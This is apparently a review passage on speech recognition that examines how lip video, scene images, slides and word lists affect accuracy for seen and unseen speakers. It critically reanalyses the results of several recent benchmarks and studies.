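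GRID makes adaptation look easier than it would be in ordinary use. One minute of its video contains 20 commands, or 120 words from a vocabulary of 51, so the system adapts on many of the words in the test. Kim and colleagues also used LRW-ID, a set of television clips in which the system must identify one of 500 words. Adapting on five minutes of video cut the error rate there from 14.2% to 12.1%. The base model had already been trained on more than 17,000 people, which probably left less room for improvement.

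Luo and colleagues also varied the number of training speakers in LRW-ID. Trained on about 385,000 clips, their baseline was 85.3% accurate with 17,551 speakers and 85.4% with 1,047. Accuracy fell to 77.5% with 100 speakers, but that model also had about a third fewer clips. As with audio speech recognition, extra speakers seem to add little once there are about a thousand.

A lip-reading model trained on hundreds of people can still fail badly for some new speakers. *Personalized Korean Lipreading as Visual Speech Recognition* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested a model on 106 people who were not in its training data. The average character error rate (CER) was 14.7%, but individual rates ranged from 1.0% to 52.2%. What people said and how they said it explained much of the spread. Ordinary speakers had a CER of 4.8% when they read sentences that also occur in the training data and 11.8%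 when they read other sentences. Announcers, actors and trainees had a CER of 22.3% when they read new sentences and 35.0% when they spoke spontaneously.

Park and colleagues then adapted the model to 12 people with high error rates, using a small LoRA-style correction. Seven minutes of video lowered the CER by 2.1 points on average, and 29 minutes lowered it by 3.6. Correcting only the visual encoder worked as well as correcting the whole model, while correcting only the decoder barely helped, so the model was learning the person's face and lip movements more than their phrases. Adapting on frontal video also improved recognition from other angles. Fine-tuning most of the weights helped the target speaker slightly more, but raised the CER for other people by 8.3 points, compared with 1.0 for the small correction.

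### New clips matched to a familiar test

GRID's commands are unlike ordinary speech, and researchers now test most recent audio-visual systems on LRS3, a collection of TED talks. Its test set is only 0.9 hours long, and the best systems now get fewer than 1% of its words wrong. In *Assessing True Generalisability of Audio-Visual Speech Recognisers*, Lin, Petridis and colleagues (2026) tested five of these systems on similar clips from other YouTube videos.

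They described every clip by age, gender, apparent skin tone, head angle, background noise, duration and speaking rate, using software to estimate most of these. For each LRS3 test clip, they found the five most similar new clips and picked one at random. They repeated the selection five times to make five test sets. The table gives the WER on LRS3 and the average over the new sets.

| System | LRS3, sound | LRS3, sound and video | New clips, sound | New clips, sound and video | New clips, video |
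|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AV-HuBERT | 2.0% | 1.50% | 23.6% | 23.5% | 65.1% |
| Auto-AVSR | 0.99% | 0.95% | 16.4% | 14.0% | 45.5% |
| USR | 1.2% | 1.10% | 21.0% | 21.5% | 57.9% |
| Whisper-Flamingo | 0.85% | 0.86% | 16.6% | 18.6% | – |
| Llama-AVSR | 0.81% | 0.77% | 15.3% | 16.5% | 81.5% |

Error rates rose by 13 to 22 points, and a larger test of about ten hours gave the same ranking with slightly lower error rates. Three of the five systems did worse with video than with sound alone, though USR's difference is small enough that it could be due to chance. The four systems that Lin and colleagues tested on video alone had earlier scored WERs of 19.1% to 34.1% on LRS3.

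Auto-AVSR was the only system that video clearly helped. Its training data included AVSpeech, which takes short clips from the same YouTube videos as the new test, so some of the test speakers may have appeared in its training data. It also trained on about twice as much audio-visual speech as its closest competitors, which could equally explain its better lip reading.

### Other reasons for the higher error rates

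Errors rose almost as steeply with sound alone, so unfamiliar faces can't explain most of the rise. The comparison is between two collections, not between seen and unseen speakers, so it doesn't isolate the effect of unfamiliar voices either.

Errors in the reference transcripts explain little of the measured WER. Whisper produced the transcripts, and Lin and colleagues found a WER of 2.3% when they checked an hour's worth by hand. A wrong word in the reference usually adds at most one error to a recogniser's count, so transcripts of this quality would add about 2 points to the recogniser's WER.

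The way the clips were cut may matter more. Lin and colleagues divided the videos at full stops, commas, question marks and exclamation marks in the machine-made transcripts. If a cut comes slightly too early or late, the clip contains part of a neighbouring phrase. A recogniser that transcribes it correctly gets an insertion error. With an average of e extra words per clip, a speaking rate of r words per second and a clip length of T seconds, these insertions add

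e / (r × T)

to the WER. At three words per second, half an extra word per clip adds 8.3 points to a two-second clip but only 3.3 points to a five-second one.

The errors fit this pattern. For AV-HuBERT, USR and Whisper-Flamingo, extra words equalled 11% to 13% of the transcript, about twice as many as wrong words. Whisper-Flamingo's WER was 22.4% on clips shorter than three seconds and 8.3% on clips of three to seven seconds. Lin and colleagues suggest instead that the systems invent words when they lack context and are too closely tuned to the clip lengths in LRS3. But the new clips are almost the same length as those in LRS3, so duration alone can't explain the difference between the two tests. Listening to the start and end of each clip would show how many of the extra words people actually spoke.

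Vocabulary was not among the seven matched factors. Not counting insertions, Lin and colleagues found error rates of 8.5% to 19.0% on words that also occur in the LRS3 test and 15.2% to 28.7% on other words. Rarer words are evidently harder, but even the shared words had far more errors than the 0.6% to 1.3% on LRS3 itself. The exact rates for the two groups of words are doubtful, because wrong and missing words together came to only 5.9% to 8.7% of all words in the new clips, and both groups can't have a higher rate than the whole unless Lin and colleagues averaged them differently. They also did not match accent or speaking style, and a rehearsed TED talk may be easier to transcribe than an ordinary YouTube video.

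Lin and colleagues fitted a line to the results:

WER on new clips = 10.4 × WER on LRS3 + 8.1

They conclude that small differences on LRS3 become about ten times as large on new clips. The line is fitted to five systems whose LRS3 results differ by only 0.73 points. A standard 95% interval for the slope runs from about −5 to 26, so these results do not establish that the slope is even positive.

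### When video makes transcripts worse

*AVSRBench* (Jain and Harte, 2026) also supports the finding that adding video can make recognition worse. It tested three of the same systems on several other collections. The table shows the WER with sound alone and with video added.

| Recordings | Auto-AVSR | AV-HuBERT | Llama-AVSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRID commands | 12.6% → 21.5% | 42.4% → 43.0% | 42.3% → 84.1% |
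| Similar commands, with noise in the speakers' headphones | 14.0% → 11.7% | 34.0% → 33.6% | 36.4% → 39.2% |
| Sentences read by volunteers | 6.7% → 10.6% | 16.6% → 18.0% | 8.2% → 15.0% |
| Zoom conversations | 25.4% → 26.4% | 36.2% → 34.4% | 88.0% → 128.5% |

Video raised the error rate in nine of the 12 comparisons. Some errors on GRID are only differences in spelling, such as "sea 1" for "c 1", but these affect the results both with and without video. Jain and Harte attribute the increase to the systems giving too much weight to visual features even when they are poor.

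The sound in these tests was mostly clear, which left little for video to improve. *Unified Speech Recognition*, the 2024 paper that introduced USR, reports that video helps only slightly on clean LRS3 recordings but helps more as background chatter gets louder. That experiment used the familiar LRS3 test, so it is uncertain whether the benefit would carry over to new collections.

How a person speaks also affects how easily they can be lip-read. Using video alone, Auto-AVSR had a WER of 26.2% on three professional lipspeakers, who are trained to speak clearly for people who lip-read, and 43.2% on women without this training who spoke the same sentences. Moving the camera 30 degrees to the side changed the WER by less than 3 points.

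People also exaggerate their lip movements when they speak in noise, a response called the Lombard effect. This may be why video helped two of the three systems on the commands recorded while speakers heard noise through headphones. Michelsanti, Tan and colleagues found in *Effects of Lombard Reflex …* (2018) that training on speech produced in noise helped a noise-removal system as much as lowering the noise by up to 5 dB. The benefit to predicted intelligibility was smaller for unseen speakers, perhaps because people exaggerate in different ways. These movements can make a face less like those in the training data, even though noise doesn't blur the image.

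### The speaker gap with and without video

*NAVIR* (Delimpasis, Moraiti and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing whether video narrows the seen/unseen gap in noise. It presents a small audio-visual recogniser for controlling robots, trained and tested on both GRID splits. In the noisy test, the machinery noise was 10 dB louder than the speech. The table gives the WER of the models after compression to run on a low-power chip. The models that use sound had noise in their training data.

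| Test sound | Input | Seen speakers | Unseen speakers | Absolute gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Sound | 2.3% | 5.2% | 2.9 points |
| Clean | Sound and video | 0.8% | 5.3% | 4.5 points |
| Noisy | Sound | 11.8% | 22.5% | 10.7 points |
| Noisy | Sound and video | 3.3% | 14.0% | 10.7 points |
| None | Video | 6.7% | 35.3% | 28.6 points |

In noise, adding video removed 8.5 errors per hundred words for both seen and unseen speakers, so the absolute gap stayed the same, but the relative gap grew from 91% to 324% because the seen speakers had fewer errors to begin with. Before compression, adding video also widened the absolute gap, from 10.6 to 13.8 points. The much larger gap for video alone suggests that this system had more trouble with new faces than with new voices.

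Besides familiarity, the two splits differ in the people tested and the amount of training. The models for seen speakers went through their training data 100 times, both before and during compression, while the models for unseen speakers went through theirs 30 times before compression and 15 times during it. The shorter training could have inflated every gap in the table. It affects the comparison between sound and video less, but lip reading may need more training than recognizing speech from sound, and the video models would then be hurt most.

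An earlier experiment on removing noise from speech found a clearer difference between seen and unseen speakers. *On Training Targets and Objective Functions for Deep-Learning-Based Audio-Visual Speech Enhancement* (Michelsanti, Tan and colleagues, 2018) used 25 GRID speakers for training and six others as unseen speakers. It compared 12 ways of training the same network, with and without video, using a predicted quality score that runs from −0.5 to 4.5. Averaged over all noise levels, video raised the score for seen speakers by 0.05 to 0.23 in all 12 cases. For unseen speakers, the change ranged from −0.06 to +0.06. Video therefore widened the gap in predicted quality between seen and unseen speakers, though a better score does not guarantee a lower WER.

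None of these studies measures the WER gap between seen and unseen speakers on the same people, with and without video. Doing so would require two equally trained models, only one of which was trained on the test speakers, and testing both on the same clips with and without video at several noise levels.

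## Images of the surroundings and other context

A camera can help a recogniser even when it shows the room instead of the speaker's lips. Suppose noise covers the last word of "put the egg in the ...". A recogniser that has only the sound must predict the word from the ones before it and may write "fridge". If a picture of the room shows a microwave and no fridge, "microwave" is more likely.

As with lip video, the recogniser can multiply the odds from the sound, the picture and the words so far. Suppose noise completely hides a word that could be "fridge" or "microwave". The sound fits both equally well, so its odds are 1. If "fridge" is three times as common as "microwave" after the words so far, but the picture fits "microwave" twelve times better, the combined odds are 1 × 12 × 1/3, or 4 to 1 in favour of "microwave".

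A picture of a kitchen contains no information about the speaker's voice, so it could be as useful for a new speaker as for a familiar one. But the recogniser learns from its training pictures which objects go with which words, and a kitchen that looks different may cause errors. Using pictures could therefore create a new gap in accuracy between familiar and unfamiliar rooms.

### Household instructions with missing words

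Chang and colleagues tested speech recognition with both unseen speakers and unseen environments. They took written instructions from ALFRED, a benchmark in which a simulated robot does household tasks, and had speech synthesisers read them aloud. Each instruction came with an image of the robot's view at the moment it finished the previous step. When the instruction is "put the egg in the microwave", the robot has usually reached the microwave already, so the image is likely to show it. A fixed camera in a real kitchen would often be less informative.

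To imitate noise, the researchers replaced whole words with random noise in both training and testing. In three conditions, they masked 20%, 40% or all of an instruction's common nouns (the 100 most frequent in the training data), and in two others, 20% or 40% of all its words. They trained on 41,474 instructions, none with the same wording as a test instruction, and tested on 5,570 from seen rooms and 5,140 from unseen ones.

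A wav2vec 2.0 encoder with frozen weights processes the sound, and a small four-layer Transformer decoder, trained from scratch, produces the text. The version with pictures also uses CLIP, a frozen network that turns images into numerical features. At each step, the decoder receives the picture's features joined to those of the previous word, then predicts the next word. The two versions are otherwise almost identical.

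WER counts every word, so Chang and colleagues also calculated the recovery rate, which counts only the masked ones:

recovery rate (RR) = masked words transcribed correctly / all masked words

relative change = (RR with pictures − RR without) / RR without

With all the common nouns masked, pictures raised the share of these nouns that the recogniser recovered from 48.0% to 56.8% in seen rooms, a relative gain of 18%. In unseen rooms, the share rose from 48.4% to 52.0%, a relative gain of 7%. The instructions are so predictable that the recogniser filled in nearly half of the missing nouns without any picture.

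### A wider gap between rooms

The next table gives the WER for one synthetic American voice that the recogniser had trained on, so the two test sets differ only in the rooms and their instructions.

| Masked words | Seen rooms, sound | Seen rooms, sound and picture | Unseen rooms, sound | Unseen rooms, sound and picture | Gap, sound | Gap, sound and picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.6% | 11.9% | 13.8% | 12.6% | 1.2 points | 0.7 points |
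| 20% of common nouns | 20.0% | 19.9% | 21.4% | 21.5% | 1.4 points | 1.6 points |
| 40% of common nouns | 26.4% | 24.5% | 27.6% | 26.2% | 1.2 points | 1.7 points |
| All common nouns | 34.0% | 30.4% | 34.7% | 33.1% | 0.7 points | 2.7 points |
| 20% of all words | 35.2% | 29.3% | 36.3% | 32.3% | 1.1 points | 3.0 points |
| 40% of all words | 49.9% | 46.4% | 51.7% | 50.2% | 1.8 points | 3.8 points |

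Pictures lowered the WER in 11 of the 12 comparisons. Without masking, they also narrowed the gap between seen and unseen rooms from 1.2 to 0.7 points. In all five masked conditions, they widened the gap because they helped more in seen rooms. With 40% of all words masked, for example, pictures lowered the WER by 3.5 points in seen rooms but only 1.5 in unseen ones.

The sound-only gap can't come from the unfamiliar rooms themselves, because the synthetic speech has no echo and this version of the recogniser never receives a picture. The instructions for the unseen rooms were probably a little harder or less like the training text. Subtracting the sound-only gap from the gap in each of the last three rows gives a rough estimate of the effect of unfamiliar pictures, about 2 points in each case. The half-point narrowing without masking is small enough to be chance.

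### Unfamiliar voices

For the test on new speakers, Chang and colleagues trained on ten synthetic voices with Indic English accents and tested on these and five others. They report only the relative change in recovery rate, which was larger for the unseen voices, even in unseen rooms. They conclude that pictures help a recogniser generalise to new speakers.

A larger relative gain does not prove that the absolute gap narrowed. If the recovery rates without pictures are R for seen voices and R′ for unseen ones, with R above R′, and the relative gains are g and g′, the gap narrows only when

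g′R′ > gR

If the rates were 60% for seen voices and 40% for unseen voices, and pictures raised them by 10% and 14% in relative terms, they would become 66% and 45.6%. The gap would grow from 20 to 20.4 points even though the unseen voices had the larger relative gain. Without the underlying rates, we can't tell whether pictures widened or narrowed the gap here.

Recovery rate is also an indirect measure of how well a recogniser handles voices. A masked word contains only noise, so an unfamiliar voice affects its recovery only by making the surrounding words harder to recognise. Recovery rate also excludes errors in the words that remain audible. In one condition with seen Indic voices, pictures raised the recovery of nouns by 5.5% but lowered the recovery of other words by 11.9%.

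All the voices are synthetic, and five are too few to represent new speakers. Masking erases some words and leaves the rest clean, whereas kitchen noise partly hides many words. Chang and colleagues call their work a proof of concept that needs testing with real speakers and more realistic noise.

They also passed the transcripts to a program that controls the simulated robot. The program completed more tasks with transcripts from the version that used pictures, and the advantage grew as they masked more nouns. They ran this test only with the American voice and in seen rooms, where pictures had helped recognition most. The program also received the correct written goal, such as finding an egg and microwaving it, so it could sometimes make up for the word "microwave" missing from a transcript.

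### Swapping in the wrong picture

An extra input can improve a network even if it provides no useful information. It may act as regularisation, making the training data harder to memorise and so improving results on new data. Developers can get this kind of benefit without a camera. To find out whether a recogniser uses what a picture shows, researchers test it with unrelated pictures.

When speech isn't masked, what the picture shows seems to matter little. In *Analyzing Utility of Visual Context in Multimodal Speech Recognition Under Noisy Conditions* (2019), unrelated pictures raised the WER by only about 0.5%, and the models were still up to 3.5% better than those trained on sound alone.

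When words are missing from the audio, the content of the image matters much more. *Looking Enhances Listening* (Srinivasan, Sanabria and Metze, 2020) used 40,000 spoken descriptions of 8,000 photographs and replaced either common nouns or words for places with silence. The table compares each model with one that received only the audio.

| Pictures | Recovery of nouns | WER, nouns masked | Recovery of places | WER, places masked |
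|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | +25.5% | −9.1% | +33.5% | −14.6% |
| Wrong in testing only | −43.5% | +28.3% | −52.7% | +17.4% |
| Wrong in training and testing | +2.8% | −6.2% | +3.1% | −10.9% |

A model trained with correct pictures did much worse than the sound-only model when given wrong ones, so it was clearly using their content. When the pictures were wrong in both training and testing, the gain in recovering missing words almost vanished, but about two thirds to three quarters of the reduction in WER remained. The pictures therefore gave the model information about the missing words, but most of the reduction in WER came from something else, probably regularisation.

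Descriptions of photographs favour this method because nearly every noun refers to something in the picture, but people in kitchens also talk about things out of view. In *Multimodal Speech Recognition with Unstructured Audio Masking* (2020), which masked words at random, unrelated pictures lowered the recovery rate by only 7% on average.

Chang and colleagues did not try giving their recogniser the wrong pictures. Its larger gains for nouns suggest that it did use the content of the pictures when words were missing. But Chang and colleagues also suggest that pictures regularise training in a way that helps with unseen speakers. If so, another form of regularisation might help just as much.

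### Real speech with pictures from videos

Recent multimodal language models accept sound and images together. To test them, Fu, Song and colleagues (2026) collected 2,002 clips of real speech from online videos in *ScreenASR-Bench*. Each clip has one word that recognisers often get wrong and a still image that provides a clue to it. The table shows how often four of these models transcribed that word correctly. The results with visual context are averages over tests with the image itself and tests with a written caption of it.

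| Clue in the image | Example | Sound only | With visual context |
|---|---|---|---|
| The written word | "capitol" printed on a map | 58.7% | 84.4% |
| The thing itself | an open landscape, for "plain" and not "plane" | 65.8% | 75.2% |
| The general scene | a video game, for the name of one of its moves | 61.6% | 68.9% |

The microwave is a clue of the second type, for which the gain was 9.4 points. Even that gain is probably larger than a camera would provide in daily use, because Fu and colleagues chose the images with a model that already had the correct word, and for about a tenth of the clips they generated an image because no video frame contained a clue. Their results show how well the models use a good clue, but not how often one is available.

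Captions improved overall accuracy more than images did. Qwen3-Omni had a WER of 5.7% with sound alone, 5.5% with the image and 4.0% with a caption. Fu and colleagues suggest that images also contain irrelevant details. They do not compare seen with unseen speakers.

Tian, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Context*, did test wrong pictures. They fine-tuned a model to write out the visual clues and the pronunciation of the speech before transcribing it. The table gives the model's CER on Chinese speech.

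| Video supplied | Talks with slides | General videos |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1.8% | 11.0% |
| Black | 4.2% | 16.3% |
| Random | 5.3% | 18.9% |

The model evidently used what the video showed, because a black screen raised the error rate and a random video raised it further. Some of the benefit may come from subtitles that spell out the speech, which Tian and colleagues had to allow for when they prepared their videos. That part of the benefit would not carry over to settings without subtitles, such as a kitchen.

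### When slides mislead

Text in a picture helps most when it matches the speech, but a model can also transcribe the text instead of the speech. In *VAPO*, Hu, Qiu and colleagues (2025) tested four multimodal models on recorded presentations. In 13% to 63% of the test clips, the transcript contained at least one word that was on the slide but was not spoken. Some of these words may be ordinary mishearings that happened to match a word on the slide.

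Adding the slide still more than doubled Qwen3-Omni's WER, from 11.7% to 24.1%. Hu and colleagues then trained a smaller model to read the slide before transcribing. Its WER with slides was 10.3%, compared with 11.8% for the original model with sound alone. *The Spoken Wikipedia Presentation Corpus* (Ranzenberger, Freisinger and colleagues, 2026) also reports that using slides without special training remains difficult.

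Sinhamahapatra and Niehues (2025), in *Do Slides Help?*, fine-tuned Phi-4-Multimodal with slides and tested it on ten conference talks. They report a 34% relative reduction in WER, which matches the fall from 18.6% to 12.2% on one set of five talks. But fine-tuning without slides lowered the WER on that set to 14.0%, so the slides account for less than a third of the improvement. On the other five talks, the model fine-tuned with slides had a WER of 8.7%, higher than the original model's 7.0%.

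Slides helped more with specialist terms. Compared with fine-tuning on sound alone, they reduced the share of these terms that the model missed or got wrong from 40.2% to 30.6% on one set of talks and from 22.3% to 14.1% on the other.

### Contact lists and other text

A phone can provide useful context without a camera. If the user says "call" followed by an unusual name, the contact list narrows the possibilities. In keyword boosting, the recogniser adds a bonus to the score of any partial transcript that matches a listed name. In keyword prompting, the names are part of the model's input. Durmus, Cen and colleagues (2026) found in *Contextual Earnings-22* that, in large systems, boosting and prompting improved accuracy by similar amounts on recorded company earnings calls.

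*How to Recognize New Words* (2026) reports that giving one model a list of words cut its errors on those words by 37% to 70%. Irrelevant entries did more harm when the correct word was missing from the list. Long lists also need filtering. In *BR-ASR*, Gong, Lv and colleagues (2025) trained a system to find the entries that best match the sound and give only those to the recogniser. With this system, expanding the list from 2,000 to 200,000 entries added 0.3 points to the word error rate and 2.9 points to the error rate on listed words.

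A list of wrong terms serves the same purpose as a wrong picture. For *IndicContextEval*, Joshi, Rathi and colleagues (2026) recorded 555 people speaking eight Indian languages about their professional fields. They gave the models 20 to 30 terms, either from the speaker's field or from an unrelated one. The terms from the speaker's field did not necessarily occur in the recording. The table gives the WER.

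| Model | No list | Right field | Wrong field |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Transcribe | 28.6% | 26.0% | 28.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18.9% | 17.5% | 19.7% |
| Sarvam Audio | 16.9% | 15.7% | 16.7% |
| Gemma 3n | 38.7% | 43.1% | 48.0% |

Gemini missed or misspelled 25.9% of the specialist terms without a list, 17.4% with the right list and 25.6% with the wrong one. Regularisation cannot explain the improvement with the right list, because the lists were not used in training. Gemma also recognised more of the terms with the right list, but its WER rose because it often repeated itself or invented text.

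Context made no detectable difference to overall accuracy in a transcription service that people already use. *No Detectable Change in Side-Level WER from Prompt-Level Context* tested about 10.6 hours of interviews from old cassettes, with and without names, biographies and local vocabulary supplied by the service's operator. With context, GPT-4o Transcribe's WER rose by a median of 0.6 points, less than it varied between repeated runs on the same recordings. Errors on the listed phrases fell slightly, but these phrases were too rare to affect the total much.

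Recognisers can also use earlier turns of a conversation as context, and recordings of those turns preserve the speaker's pronunciation. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Conversational Context for LLM-Based ASR*, tested what happens when a recogniser mishears a name and the assistant repeats the mistake. With synthetic speech and no context, Qwen3-Omni transcribed 74.0% of the names correctly the next time. Accuracy was 67.6% when the model was given a transcript of the faulty exchange, and 72.0% when the original recording replaced the user's transcript. Fine-tuning on such conversations raised accuracy to 77.2% with the transcript and 82.8% with the recording.

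This problem is especially likely to affect new speakers, because an error caused by their accent can become context for their next sentence. Li and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on real speech in regional Mandarin accents and Cantonese, using another recording of the same person as context. The recording helped more than its transcript did, which fits the evidence that models can adapt to examples in their input.

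### Robots and smart glasses

Robots already have cameras, so adding images to speech recognition would need little extra equipment. In *Late Breaking Results*, Nan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a model to turn speech and camera images directly into a simulated robot's movements, without producing a transcript. They trained it on 22 synthetic voices and tested it on ten others with accents that were not in the training data.

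| Model | Tasks | Training voices | New accents | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate LoRAs for speech and task | Spatial | 89.2% | 85.4% | 3.8 points |
| Separate LoRAs for speech and task | Object | 86.0% | 84.8% | 1.2 points |
| Single LoRA | Spatial | 69.0% | 68.4% | 0.6 points |
| Single LoRA | Object | 69.0% | 38.0% | 31.0 points |

The figures are the share of attempts in which the robot completed its task. With 500 attempts per condition, the 3.8-point and 1.2-point gaps could be due to chance, but the 31-point drop could not. Each set has only ten tasks, so the model may need to recognize only enough of an instruction to distinguish it from the other nine. All versions used the camera, so the experiment does not show whether pictures make a robot less sensitive to accents.

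A robot that has images of its surroundings can still misunderstand a badly garbled instruction. *I Speak and You Find* (2025) describes a system that finds objects in a 3D scene from spoken descriptions. Using the sound as well as the transcript raised its accuracy from 45.6% to 47.0%, but it could still choose the wrong object when an accent or noise caused several wrong words in a row. In *Talking to Robots*, Pekarek Rosin, Gachot and colleagues (2025) found that four recognisers with similar scores on standard tests performed very differently on accented, noisy and impaired speech.

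Smart glasses can supply images of what the wearer is facing. *VisionClaw* (2026) connects Ray-Ban Meta glasses to Google's Gemini and sends the model audio and about one image per second. Gemini answers without first producing a transcript, so WER would not fully measure how well it understands a new speaker.

Tests for smart glasses have mostly concentrated on sound. *WearVox* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests voice assistants on 3,842 recordings made with several microphones on AI glasses, and checks whether the assistants can tell requests from background conversation. *The SLT 2026 SmartGlasses Challenge* (2026) provides 106 hours of Mandarin conversations and meetings. *The USTC-NERCSLIP Systems for the CHiME-8 MMCSG Challenge* (2024) reports better live transcription when the recogniser also used motion data from the glasses, perhaps because head movements help to show when the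 wearer is talking.

No company appears to have published how much pictures, word lists or motion data change the gap between seen and unseen speakers in a deployed product. The cassette study compares results with and without context, but it doesn't separate seen from unseen speakers, and outsiders don't know whose voices the commercial models were trained on. A company with its own training records could test this by transcribing the same recordings of seen and unseen speakers with and without the extra signal. VisionClaw already has a sound-only mode, which its developers added to save battery power.
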